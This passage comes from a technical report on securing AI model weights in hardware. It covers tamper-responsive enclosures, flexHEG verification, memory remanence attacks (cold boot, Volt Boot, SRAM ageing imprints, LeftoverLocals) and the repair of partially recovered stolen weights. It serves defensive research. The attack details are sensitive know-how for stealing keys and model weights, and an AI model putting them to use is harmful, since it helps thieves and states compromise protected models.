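AMD says the tamper response should immediately erase all *unprotected* secrets. Keys that the module has encrypted can stay, so IBM's card can leave wrapped private keys in flash. The standard covers the module's keys and other security parameters. If a server sends decrypted weights from a Level 4 module to an ordinary accelerator, the certificate does not cover the accelerator's memory.

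IBM designed the 4770 to meet Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. NIST scheduled FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list in September 2026, so a buyer should check for a current certificate under the new version, FIPS 140-3.

### Enclosures that need no battery

Batteries need replacing, and the keys can be lost if one dies. An alternative is to derive the key from the enclosure itself with a physically unclonable function (PUF), which turns small manufacturing differences into a secret value. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a mesh whose electrodes vary slightly in capacitance, their ability to store charge. At startup, the device measures these differences and calculates from them a key-encryption key, which it uses to decrypt its other keys.

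If someone drills through the mesh while the device is off, the capacitances change. The device then calculates the wrong key, and the encrypted keys stay unreadable. The device doesn't need to raise an alarm or clear any memory, because it never stored the correct key.

The device has to distinguish drilling from ordinary changes in temperature and humidity. It corrects small measurement errors so that it calculates the same key on a warm day and a cold one, but too much correction would also hide the effect of a very small hole. Stricter limits on correction improve security but make an undamaged device more likely to lock out its owner.

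A PUF also gives less protection while the device is running, because the key is then in its circuits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that remeasuring the enclosure and calculating a key might take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds. An attacker might also use laboratory equipment to read the key as it passes through a register. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests actively probing the enclosure once the device is on, which would add fast detection to the battery-free protection the PUF provides when the device is off.

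Petrie and Aarne raise another problem with permanently disabling an accelerator when someone tampers with it. A PUF could protect the firmware that the accelerator needs, but one leaked copy of that firmware might unlock every device that uses it. This problem matters less for model weights. A thief needs the PUF key to read the file unless the weights have already leaked, in which case destroying another copy would have little value.

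### Extending tamper response to AI accelerators

The most detailed public plan for such an enclosure around AI accelerators is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which would let an AI developer prove how it uses its accelerators without revealing its models. A processor inside a secure enclosure would monitor each accelerator, or a group of them, and check that their use follows agreed rules, such as a limit on training computation.

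According to Petrie and Aarne, *tamper evidence* is enough if inspectors only need to verify past activity, because an attacker who broke into many enclosures would probably leave signs that the inspectors could find. Guaranteeing future behaviour requires *tamper response*, which would permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker could bypass the rules or extract keys.

Protecting weights also requires the device to respond to tampering, because discovering a broken seal after a theft does not recover the stolen copy. Passive materials alone are therefore not enough. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes shape-memory materials that leave a lasting mark of tampering without needing power. An owner who sees the mark could still avoid loading another model onto the device. Smith and Weingart are more sceptical of relying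 on evidence of tampering alone, because they fear a skilled attacker could reassemble a device well enough to fool a trained inspector.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that deleting information is generally easier than destroying a chip's ability to function. In this respect, protecting weights is easier than enforcing rules, because to keep a model secret, the enclosure can erase the keys and readable weights but leave the accelerator physically intact. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator send frequent signals that all is well, so that staff can investigate any device that stops sending them.

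Cooling is the main engineering obstacle. The IBM 4770 draws at most about 23 watts, according to IBM's *4770 Data Sheet*, while one B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure for the B200 would have to remove roughly fifty times as much heat without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne discuss letting air through a metal-coated foam. The foam would block any straight path through it, and the device could check the foam's shape by radio. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a separate loop outside.

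The size of the enclosure involves another trade-off. A small enclosure around a single chip gives attackers less surface to attack, but the manufacturer has to design it closely around that chip. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop, but one breach would expose many accelerators, and a technician might need to open the rack to replace a failed part. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding spare accelerators so the rack can keep working after a few failures.

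The flexHEG plan was at an early stage when it was published in April 2025. Its list of future research projects begins with building a tamper-evident enclosure. Its target was to have flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for major data-centre construction. But its estimate was that changes built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmodified hardware, counting from when manufacturers began work. Even if they had begun in April 2025, the modified accelerators would not have displaced the others before the end of 2028. Adding parts to existing accelerators would be faster, though attackers may find those parts easier to disconnect.

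One rough guess is that buyers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with strong support from senior decision-makers. On a hypothetical $30,000 accelerator, 1 to 2 percent is $300 to $600. These figures are limits on what buyers might accept, not cost estimates from a finished product.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the best existing enclosures may already be inadequate against some attackers. Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor. The manufacturers publish little about their defences, so outsiders have difficulty assessing them. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per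 device. The cost matters because a method that takes a laboratory six months might be worthwhile for one server holding an unreleased model but impractical for a thousand inspected accelerators.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) proposes a more drastic measure, physically destroying a GPU when someone tampers with it. Only four of its eight tests clearly destroyed the chip, and the method would endanger people handling the equipment and require permits for storage, transport and use.

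### Disabled sensors, cold and flat batteries

An attacker may try to disable the sensors before opening the enclosure, so designers treat a missing signal as a possible attack. Thales' *Hardware Reference* describes an external detector that keeps a circuit closed in normal use, so that tampering opens it. Such a simple circuit gives little information about how it was opened or whether someone has altered it. IBM's layered mesh is harder to defeat because the monitor measures several properties and an attacker has to repeat the work at each layer. Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that the response doesn't depend on a single component an attacker could target.

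Cold can defeat erasure because SRAM can keep its data at low temperatures even with its power line connected to ground. Smith and Weingart's circuit therefore erases the keys before the memory gets that cold. The 4770 also responds to abnormally fast temperature changes, so it may be able to act before sudden cooling reaches the temperature limit. Smith and Weingart's software also inverts the stored bits periodically to limit imprinting.

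As its battery drains, a device must either erase its keys or lose its tamper protection. IBM's card erases its keys while the battery still has enough power to do so. A Thales Luna module logs a warning when the charge is low and decommissions itself if the battery is empty or missing, whatever the owner's settings. The battery in the Thales adapter is expected to last ten years, but the owner should still monitor it, since forgetting to replace it could disable an expensive device.

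The main battery may also be outside the protected enclosure, where an attacker can disconnect it. In a mailing-list discussion, a contributor to Cryptech (2015) proposed adding a coin cell inside the enclosure to power a small circuit that monitors the outside supply and erases the keys as soon as that supply is lost. The cell would need to run the circuit only for the short time an erasure takes, but any brief failure of the outside supply would also erase the keys.

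### False alarms and deliberate triggering

A tamper circuit has to respond before anyone can confirm an attack, so some false alarms are unavoidable. For example, IBM ships the 4770 card in an insulated box with gel packs and warns that temperatures below −34°C in transit, or air pressure equivalent to an altitude above 16,400 feet, could trigger the sensors. The minimum in storage is +1°C, so an unheated warehouse could destroy a card without any tampering.

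False alarms become more serious in large data centres. If an operator has 100,000 accelerators and each has a false alarm once every 1,000 years on average, the operator will see about 100 false alarms a year. Staff can inspect the accelerator and reload the model if an alarm only erases keys and readable weights, but if each alarm permanently disables the hardware, the operator loses about 100 accelerators a year.

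Pausing instead of erasing at moderate readings prevents some of these losses. IBM's soft tamper does this for temperature and voltage, and Thales logs mild events as warnings that clear automatically. A pause is unsuitable for a broken mesh because an attacker could use the delay to reach the keys.

Returning an erased device to service is risky even when the alarm was probably false. Smith and Weingart explain that once the tamper response has erased a card's secrets, the manufacturer cannot reliably distinguish an untouched card from one that an attacker has modified and reassembled. They designed a revival procedure that would erase any remaining secrets and require a new certificate, which could mark the card as revived, but IBM's support team decided not to offer it. An AI company could instead reuse such hardware for public models, where a hidden modification would expose less.

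Someone may also trigger an erasure to disable a device. This can be much easier than stealing a key, because the attacker only has to set off a tamper sensor. For example, if a model that helps hospital staff read scans ran on a computer in an unlocked room, a vandal could make it unavailable by opening the case. It would stay unavailable until someone had checked the computer and restored its keys. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce this risk but would also help thieves.

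The hospital can deal with most of the problem outside the tamper circuit by keeping a second computer in another room, locking up the equipment and having staff ready to read scans without the model. A key server can restore the keys after a technician has replaced or inspected the device, but it should not do so automatically, because a thief could then wait for the keys to be restored. Software erase commands need strong authentication, and a command that works on only one device, like IBM's, limits how much an attacker can erase with a stolen credential.

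## What working memory keeps after power is cut

If the power runs out 15 milliseconds after two accelerators start overwriting the example model, each has cleared 45 GB of its 70 GB share. Each still holds the other 25 GB of readable weights in HBM that has just lost power.

Engineers call working memory volatile, but its contents fade gradually after power is cut, over a time that depends on the chip and its temperature. This delay matters most when someone captures a running device. On a shared accelerator the power stays on, so the main risk is data left for the next customer. An imprint can last much longer than either kind of leftover data, and may remain months after the owner retires the device.

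### How DRAM and SRAM hold a bit

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, with one transistor as a switch. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Manufacturers choose this interval to suit the leakiest cells at high temperatures, so most cells can hold their charge for much longer.

An SRAM cell usually has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so one side of the cell stays at a high voltage and the other at a low voltage while the power is on. The remaining two transistors connect the cell to the rest of the chip for reading and writing.

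After a power cut, the high side of an SRAM cell drains through transistors that are switched off but still leak slightly. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, estimate how long the bit survives:

retention time ≈ *C* × Δ*V* / *I*

Here *C* is the capacitance of the high side, Δ*V* is how far its voltage can fall before the cell loses the bit, and *I* is the leakage current. Leakage drops steeply as the chip gets colder, so its data lasts longer. The same principle applies to DRAM, whose capacitors take longer to drain because they hold far more charge.

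When the power returns, whichever of the two inverters in an SRAM cell switches on first sets the bit. If enough of the old charge remains, the old value comes back. Otherwise, small manufacturing differences between the transistors determine the bit, and most cells are consistent, each returning to its own starting value every time.

### Cold boot attacks on DRAM

In 2008, Halderman and colleagues showed that an attacker could switch off a computer and still read its memory, because the contents decay slowly. They cooled DRAM chips to about −50°C with spray from an upturned can of compressed air. Semiconductor Engineering quotes their finding that typically fewer than 1 percent of the bits had decayed after 10 minutes without power. An attacker could use that time to move the memory to another machine or restart the same machine with different software, and then search the contents for disk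 encryption keys.

An error rate of 1 percent does little to protect keys or weights. A 256-bit key would have two or three wrong bits, which an attacker could find by trial and error. If the errors were independent, about 85 percent of 16-bit weights would be read correctly. Researchers have recovered a neural network from a small device with a cold boot attack.

Manufacturers of phones and other small devices solder the memory in place, so an attacker can't easily move it. *SRAM Has No Chill* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2025) describes how an attack called FROST got around this by restarting the phone from other software while its memory still held data.

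Processor makers have since made DRAM contents harder to interpret. According to Mahmod and Hicks, every Intel processor since the sixth generation can scramble data in DRAM with a session key and pseudo-random numbers. Scrambling was introduced to reduce electrical noise and is much weaker than encryption. In *Cold Boot Attacks Are Still Hot* (2017), Yitbarek and colleagues undid the scrambling on sixth-generation Intel processors and extracted encryption keys. Memory encryption is a much better defence, because an attacker who freezes the memory gets only ciphertext. The key stays in the processor and disappears when the processor loses power, unless someone has kept that part of the chip powered.

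### What this means for HBM

HBM is a form of DRAM, so the 25 GB left on each accelerator in the example would not disappear the instant the power failed. The 2008 figure doesn't show how long it would last, because Halderman and colleagues tested separate, chilled chips from a much older generation, whereas HBM sits in the same package as a processor that may be producing more than a kilowatt of heat. Memory that is hot when the power fails loses its data sooner. An owner who wants to rely on decay needs a measurement for the particular type of HBM, made at the lowest temperature to which an attacker could cool it.

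The packaging also makes HBM difficult to remove. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of security in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, that opening the package to probe the HBM would be hard and would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA therefore excludes such attacks from the threats its confidential mode is meant to stop. That is reasonable for a cloud service, but a state laboratory with several captured accelerators could accept destroying some of them.

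An easier attack would be to restart the accelerator and read its memory through its own processor before the data decays. This could work if the accelerator lets new software run before wiping the memory. Gu and colleagues infer, partly from NVIDIA's patents, that in confidential mode a security processor can reset the GPU, deleting the session keys and wiping the memory before anything outside can read it.

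Semiconductor Engineering warns that changes in chip design may make retention a bigger problem. Manufacturers increasingly build processors from several smaller chips, called chiplets, which often have their own memory. An attacker could find this separate memory easier to isolate and cool.

### How long SRAM holds its data

Hoque and colleagues measured how long SRAM in a Texas Instruments microcontroller keeps data without power. They stored a picture in 2 KB of the memory, switched it off for a set time, and compared what remained with the original. At room temperature, visible damage began after about 14 milliseconds, and the picture was gone after 45. Individual cells varied widely, with most losing their bit after between 12 and just over 30 milliseconds. At −25°C, nearly all of the picture survived for 600 milliseconds.

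*SRAM Has No Chill* reports a very different result for the Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with a newer processor. Mahmod and Hicks cooled it to −40°C for an hour and cut the power for a few milliseconds. About half the bits in its cache, the fast memory beside the processor's cores, were wrong when power returned, which is no better than guessing.

Differences in manufacturing probably explain much of this gap. Hoque and colleagues also compared three separate SRAM chips, made with 250, 150 and 90 nanometre processes, and found that the oldest type kept its data longest. Smaller transistors leak more, so their cells lose data sooner. AI accelerators have far smaller transistors than any of these chips, so their SRAM probably loses its data within milliseconds, although neither study tested an accelerator.

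But even closely related chips can differ. McMahan, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Challenging On-Chip SRAM Security with Boot-State Statistics*, tested another microcontroller from the same Texas Instruments family. Nearly all of its bits were intact a fraction of a second after power-off, and they were not all gone until 3 seconds after. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that a few milliseconds without power will clear an SRAM unless someone has measured that chip on its actual circuit board, where other components may keep supplying a little current.

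### Volt Boot

An attacker who can keep SRAM powered doesn't have to slow the decay of its contents. Modern processors have separate power supplies for different parts of the chip, and the pins for these supplies are accessible from outside. In the Volt Boot attack, which Mahmod and Hicks first published in 2022, an external supply holds the SRAM at its normal voltage while the rest of the device loses power and restarts. Software the attacker controls then reads the memory.

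Mahmod and Hicks tested three Arm processors:

| Processor | Memory | Data recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom BCM2711 and BCM2837, in the Raspberry Pi 4 and 3 | Level 1 caches and vector registers | 100% |
| The same two processors | Level 2 cache | None, because the startup process overwrites it |
| NXP i.MX535 | 128 KB of general on-chip memory | 97.3%, because startup code overwrites a small part |

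The 100 percent figure describes how well the memory kept its contents, but an attacker may not find everything a program was using. On a Raspberry Pi 4 running Linux, Mahmod and Hicks recovered all of a 4 KB block of test data, but only 86 to 92 percent when the test data was as large as the 32 KB cache, because other programs had pushed some of it out.

The risk to model weights depends on where the chip keeps them. A cache holds only the small part of a large model that the processor is using at that moment. But some AI chips keep all their weights in SRAM, where Volt Boot could in principle expose the whole model. The attack could also expose a decryption key, which is small enough to stay in a cache or register.

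Scaling the attack up to a server would be difficult. Mahmod and Hicks found that the external supply has to withstand a brief surge of current when the main supply disconnects. The Raspberry Pi 4 drew at most 0.6 amps from the external supply before the cut. An accelerator that uses 1,200 watts at roughly 1 volt draws over 1,000 amps. An attacker might be able to use a separate, smaller supply that feeds only the memory, if the accelerator's design includes one.

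### Data left for the next user

When a program frees memory on an NVIDIA GPU, the driver is responsible for scrubbing it before another user can have it. Gu and colleagues studied this process on the H100. Normally the driver sends overwrite commands to a copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data. The driver and the path to the GPU have to be trustworthy, because anyone who controls the host computer could change or drop the commands.

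NVIDIA's confidential mode assumes that the host may be hostile. The driver runs inside a protected virtual machine and uses SEC2, a security processor on the GPU, in place of the copy engine:

1. The driver divides the memory to be freed into chunks and writes an overwrite command for each one.
2. It signs the commands with a key that it shares with SEC2.
3. SEC2 checks each signature, then fills the chunk with zeros.
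4. SEC2 signals that the chunk is finished. After the last one, it also flushes the GPU's caches and reports that the whole block is clear.

The signatures stop the host from altering a command, but the commands aren't encrypted, so the host can see when scrubbing happens. The completion signals have no protection, possibly because SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker on the host could tamper with these signals, and a false one might lead the driver to treat memory as clean before SEC2 has cleared it. They did not demonstrate recovering data this way, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA.

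Most of their evidence comes from watching the open-source driver, since the GPU's own firmware is closed. This evidence shows that the driver orders the scrubbing and shows how SEC2 should carry it out, but it doesn't show what the memory contains afterwards. A cloud operator could check that directly by filling an accelerator's memory with a known pattern, releasing the accelerator, and then searching its memory for the pattern as the next customer.

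Driver scrubbing also doesn't clear memory that stays with the same program. PyTorch, a common framework for running models, keeps freed GPU memory in reserve for quick reuse. If a server replaces one customer's adapter with another's without restarting the program, the old adapter may remain in that reserve until new data happens to overwrite it, so the program has to overwrite it deliberately.

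Scrubbing HBM doesn't reach the small SRAM memories inside a GPU either. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits, showed that GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not always clear their local memory, a fast working area, between programs. An attacker's program running on the same GPU could read what another program had left there. On one AMD graphics card, this leaked about 5.5 MB each time the victim's program used the GPU, or about 181 MB for each question to a language model with 7 billion weights, which was enough to reconstruct the model's answers to another user.

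Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered text in this demonstration, not weights. But pieces of the weights also pass through local memory during a calculation, so an attacker might collect them over many runs. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not observe the leak on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested. Apple fixed it in newer processors, Qualcomm and Imagination released patches for some products, and AMD announced a driver mode that clears local memory between programs. Older devices without these updates may still be vulnerable.

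### How stored data ages a memory cell

An SRAM cell keeps one transistor switched on while it holds a 1, and the matching transistor on the other side while it holds a 0. The constant voltage gradually raises the active transistor's switching threshold, which makes the transistor slower. Engineers call this bias temperature instability, and it is worse in a hot chip.

The slower transistor is at a disadvantage when the cell settles to a 0 or 1 at the next power-up. A cell that has held a 1 for a long time therefore becomes more likely to start as a 0, and vice versa. Overwriting the old data doesn't repair the transistors. Someone who reads the memory immediately after power-up and reverses every bit can estimate what it used to hold.

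The estimate contains errors because some cells are naturally biased toward one starting value too strongly for ageing to reverse. In one of the microcontrollers that Mahmod and Hicks examined in *UnTrustZone* (2024), about 90 percent of the cells each started with the same value every time before any ageing. An attacker who knows the cells' starting values from when the chip was new can correct some errors by looking for changes.

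Hovanes, Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs*, suggest that a dishonest manufacturer could record this information before selling the chips and use it when the chips return as electronic waste. They aged new chips in a laboratory to imitate discarded ones. They note that an NSA manual from 2014 treats SRAM as sanitised as soon as it loses power. *Aging-Induced Data Imprinting in SRAM Arrays*, a 2026 thesis, extends the work to chips from several manufacturers.

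| Study | Chips | Conditions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan and colleagues | Three Texas Instruments MSP430 microcontrollers, 130 nm | About 100,000 writes of the same data in a heated chamber | 27.3% of bits correct, 3.8% wrong, the rest undecided |
| Hovanes and colleagues | Six Microchip 64-kilobit SRAM chips | 85°C for up to 12 hours | Stored picture became visible; no percentage |
| Mahmod and Hicks | Microchip SAML11 microcontroller | 85°C and 4 times normal voltage for 16 hours | 97.2% |
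| Mahmod and Hicks | NXP LPC55S69 microcontroller | 85°C and raised voltage for 24 hours | 87–89% from one chip, 95.8% from three |
| Mahmod and Hicks | Broadcom BCM2837, instruction cache | 85°C and 1.8 times normal voltage for 120 hours | 79.2% |
| Mahmod and Hicks | Broadcom BCM2711, caches | Twice normal voltage for 120 hours | About 93% |
| *Aging-Induced Data Imprinting in SRAM Arrays* | Several makers and generations | Heat; the imprint also depended on time and voltage | Patterns visible for months at room temperature |

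These recovery rates use different scoring methods. Mahmod and Hicks guess every bit, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. McMahan and colleagues predict a bit only where the evidence is strong enough. They calculated that one of their chips could reveal at most about 13 percent of the stored information, even with readings from before and after, so they combined three chips holding the same secret.

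Combining readings from several chips is a particular concern for models, because a company may load identical weights onto thousands of devices. In the LPC55S69 test, a majority vote among three chips cut the error rate from 12.4 to 4.2 percent. If the errors were independent, about 12 percent of 16-bit weights would be recovered exactly with one chip and about 50 percent with three. Mahmod and Hicks cut the three-chip error rate to 1.7 percent by also using readings taken when the chips were new. The vote works only if every device keeps the same weight in the same memory cells.

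### Accelerated ageing and ordinary use

The highest recovery rates come from attacks that create the imprint deliberately. In *UnTrustZone*, the attacker has the device while the secret is still in its SRAM. The attacker uses high voltage to freeze the processor and hold the data in place, then ages the cells with heat and voltage for hours. The device later erases its memory as designed, but the imprint has already formed.

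An owner can prevent this attack by overwriting the weights before giving up the device, since a later holder can't burn in data that is no longer there. The imprint from the device's working life remains, and the evidence about it is mixed. In one of Mahmod and Hicks's tests, 16 hours at 85°C and normal voltage caused no significant change. They say ordinary ageing takes decades to leave exploitable traces. Yet Hovanes and colleagues could see a stored picture after 4 hours at the same temperature, and they report no increase in voltage. They used a different type of chip and compared each chip with its state when new, which brings out fainter traces.

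*UnTrustZone* claims to speed up imprinting by a factor of more than 100 million, but this figure is a poor guide to how long natural imprinting takes. Multiplying the 16-hour test by 100 million gives more than 180,000 years. Imprinting is fast at first and then slows more and more, so a few decades might leave a faint trace, while the laboratory conditions leave a stronger one than would ever occur naturally.

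McMahan and colleagues mention a real case in which a bank's security module had keys that were still readable in its SRAM at power-up, although other researchers described this as one of the most extreme examples. Such a module may hold the same keys in the same place for years.

Most memory in an AI server is used very differently from the memory in the bank module. A cache receives new data constantly, so each cell spends some time holding 0 and some holding 1. Chips that store a fixed model in SRAM are closer to the bank module, especially if they run hot and the model is rarely replaced. None of the imprint experiments in the table tested HBM, which is a type of DRAM. Reading power-up values as those experiments did wouldn't work on DRAM, because its cells have no competing inverters.

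Ageing can also leave traces outside memory, in the configurable wiring of FPGAs, which cloud companies rent to one customer after another. In *Pentimento* (2024), Drewes and colleagues used FPGAs in Amazon's cloud to show that holding a wire at a constant 0 or 1 ages it in a way that slightly changes how fast it passes signals. A later customer can measure the delay and infer the value without touching the hardware. In one scenario, Drewes and colleagues recovered an encryption key. Fixed weights built into an FPGA's wiring might be exposed in the same way, even if the cloud company wipes the configuration between customers.

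### Matching defences to residues

| Defence | Residue it addresses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting memory between users | Data left for the next user | Misses any memory the command does not cover |
| Overwriting memory at startup | Data retained in the same device; power-up traces of an imprint | Does not protect DRAM that an attacker moves to another machine |
| Encrypting memory | Data retained in DRAM | On-chip SRAM usually still holds readable data |
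| Inverting or moving stored data | Imprint from ordinary use | Stops if an attacker freezes the processor |
| Sensors that trigger erasure | Chilled memory and forced imprint | Must tolerate normal changes in voltage and temperature |
| Irradiating the chip | Imprint at disposal | Can damage the chip |

Overwriting SRAM at startup is the most useful addition for small devices, since Volt Boot and the imprint attacks both depend on reading the memory after a restart. The overwrite has to happen in hardware or in permanent startup code, because an attacker could avoid a software wipe by loading different software. Marking a cache as invalid makes the processor ignore the old contents, but special debugging instructions can still read them.

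Few chips clear all their SRAM at startup. Mahmod and Hicks calculate that the LPC55S69 would need 640 microseconds to clear 320 KB, a delay that some embedded products can't accept. Other products use the SRAM's power-up values to identify the device or generate random numbers. A designer could let the chip read a small reserved area for this purpose and clear everything else. Requiring signed startup software also helps, if debugging connections require authentication too.

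A device can limit ordinary imprinting by inverting its stored data at regular intervals, as Smith and Weingart's coprocessor did with its keys. For this to work, each cell needs to spend about half its time holding a 0 and half holding a 1. When McMahan and colleagues inverted only one write in five, a small amount of information still leaked. A chip with a whole model in SRAM could instead load the weights at a different position each time it starts, which would also make it harder to combine readings from several devices.

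Neither method stops a forced imprint, because the high voltage halts the processor that would invert or move the data. The device needs a separate circuit that detects the high voltage and erases the memory. One Nuvoton microcontroller that Mahmod and Hicks tested already resets its SRAM when the core voltage reaches nearly twice its normal level, but an attacker could stay below that limit and apply the stress for longer.

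Faster erasure could help against cold boot attacks on SRAM. Semiconductor Engineering describes a method from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology that resets every SRAM cell to the same value within 5 nanoseconds by changing the voltage beneath the transistors. A tamper circuit might finish the erasure before the power failed. The chip would need the circuitry built in when it was made, so the method can't protect existing accelerators.

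The 2026 thesis tested radiation on chips that already had an imprint. A dose of about 50 to 100 krad removed nearly all traces from most of the aged chips. That is at least a hundred times the dose that would normally kill a person, so the owner would have to send the chips to an industrial irradiation plant. It can also damage ordinary electronics. Irradiation therefore makes sense mainly for chips that held valuable data unchanged for years and that the owner doesn't intend to resell, and the owner could pay to have those shredded instead.

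## How usable a damaged copy of the weights is

When the power failed in the earlier example, each of the two accelerators still held 25 GB of readable weights. A thief who recovered both parts would have 36 percent of the model, with some bits wrong. The value of this copy depends on which bits are wrong, which parts are missing and how much the thief can repair.

Most of the evidence comes from engineers who study accidental memory faults. They usually measure how badly a model performs with the errors left in place. A thief has time to correct errors before running the model, so a stolen copy may still be useful at error rates that would make a running system unusable.

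### DeepFreeze

In *DeepFreeze* (2021), Won, Chatterjee and colleagues report what they describe as the first cold boot attack to recover a model from a small device. They attacked a Raspberry Pi hosting Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. Even if the owner stored the model files encrypted, the software had to decrypt them in the Pi's memory before sending the model to the stick. The team chilled that memory with an air duster, restarted the Pi with their own software and copied what remained. Their equipment cost less than $10, while they estimate that earlier physical attacks on models needed equipment costing from $1,000 to over $100,000.

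The model was stored in two files. One described the architecture in structured text, so the team could fix its errors with a syntax checker and a dictionary, and they recovered it every time. From it they learned how many weights to look for in the other file, which they recovered with a reported error rate of 0.04 percent. They repeated the attack 100 times on each of six image classifiers, and the recovered copies lost at most 0.5 percent of the original model's accuracy.

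These results required thorough cooling. The team recovered 99.96 percent of the memory's bits at −30°C, 99 percent at −20°C and 62 percent at −10°C. Guessing would get about half the bits right. A majority vote over five attempts hardly helped, because the errors tended to fall in the same places.

The paper calls the host's main memory SRAM, but a Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM, so the temperatures are not evidence about SRAM. The error rates are also inconsistent. The paper gives a 0.00027 percent chance that a 1 decays to a 0, and a much smaller chance of the reverse. At those rates, errors would affect fewer than 0.01 percent of 32-bit weights, not the 0.04 percent reported. If the 0.04 percent refers to bits, which would match the 99.96 percent recovery, about 1.3 percent of the weights would contain an error. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

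### Repairing a model by copying the original

Won and colleagues also tested the higher error rates of earlier cold boot attacks, in which 1 percent of the 1s became 0s and 0.1 percent of the 0s became 1s. At these rates, the relative drop in accuracy reached 70 percent.

To repair these copies, the team first set implausible weights to zero, meaning any outside the range −5 to 5 or closer to zero than 0.00001. Then they used knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. This brought the relative drop below 10 percent in most tests, although one of the six CIFAR-10 networks still lost up to 13.6 percent. The team didn't need the original training data, since similar unlabelled images also worked.

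The model being imitated was evidently the intact original, because imitating a damaged copy would only reproduce its mistakes. A thief therefore needs continued access to a working version. In the DeepFreeze scenario, the thief can restart the victim's device and query it. Erasing the device prevents this, but the thief could still query the same model through a public service or on another device.

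With a tenth of the original training images, the repair brought three of the networks to within about 4 to 7 percent of their original accuracy. The same architectures trained from scratch on as many images fell 34 to 36 percent short. But the repaired copies were also trained on the original model's outputs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the damaged weights.

A damaged copy can also help an attacker fool the original model. In one test, Won and colleagues found that almost 98 percent of the images altered to fool the original also fooled a lightly damaged copy. Reconstructing the training images from such a copy worked much less well.

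All of these were image models, and most were small. Language models have far more weights, usually in shorter number formats, so the results don't directly apply to them.

### How many weights contain an error

Suppose each bit is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. A weight with *n* bits is entirely correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the share of weights containing an error is:

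share affected = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Bit error rate | 16-bit weights affected | 8-bit weights affected | 4-bit weights affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 57.0% | 34.4% |

At a bit error rate of 0.1 percent, about 1.1 billion of the example model's 70 billion weights would contain an error. Real errors often cluster, in which case the same number of wrong bits affects fewer weights but can damage each one slightly more. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a Phi language model averaged 63.97 on 13 benchmarks with one wrong bit in a weight and 61.92 with two.

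The accelerator's own error correction could help a thief. According to *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), modern GPUs store 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data, typically in a code that can correct one wrong bit. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, about 97 percent of these blocks would have no more than one error. A thief who restarted the accelerator and read its memory through the normal controller might recover those blocks intact, provided the controller still applied the code. At an error rate of 1 percent, only about 24 percent of the blocks would be correctable.

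### Why some bits matter more than others

Many language models use BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a number *e*, and seven fraction bits *m*. For ordinary values, the weight is:

weight = (−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × 1.*m*

In a floating-point weight, the exponent sets the scale and the fraction gives the finer value. One wrong bit can make almost no difference if it is in the fraction, but in the exponent it can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

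| Part of the weight | Bits | Effect of one wrong bit | Does the error stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | Reverses the sign | No |
| Highest exponent bit | 1 | Multiplies or divides by 2^128 | Almost always |
| Next four exponent bits | 4 | Multiplies or divides by between 256 and 2^64 | Usually |
| Last three exponent bits | 3 | Multiplies or divides by 2, 4 or 16 | Seldom |
| Fraction | 7 | Changes the weight by at most half | No |

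Ko and colleagues tested how bit errors affect Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, by putting errors in one bit position at a time. Errors in the sign and fraction bits had no significant effect until the error rate reached one bit in 100,000. Errors in the highest exponent bit could ruin the model at a rate of one in a trillion, which is so low that most runs contained no error. *LM-Fix* (2025) similarly found that errors in the least significant bits did not meaningfully change how well language models, including those with 8-bit weights, predicted text.

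The most harmful errors are also the easiest to find. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its highest exponent bit. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this bit was always 0 in some transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Anyone repairing such a model can set the bit back to 0. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024) found that in T5, an older language model, the next four exponent bits were 0 in only about 1 percent of cases. The first five exponent bits of a T5 weight are therefore nearly always 01111, so a thief could correct most errors in them without the original.

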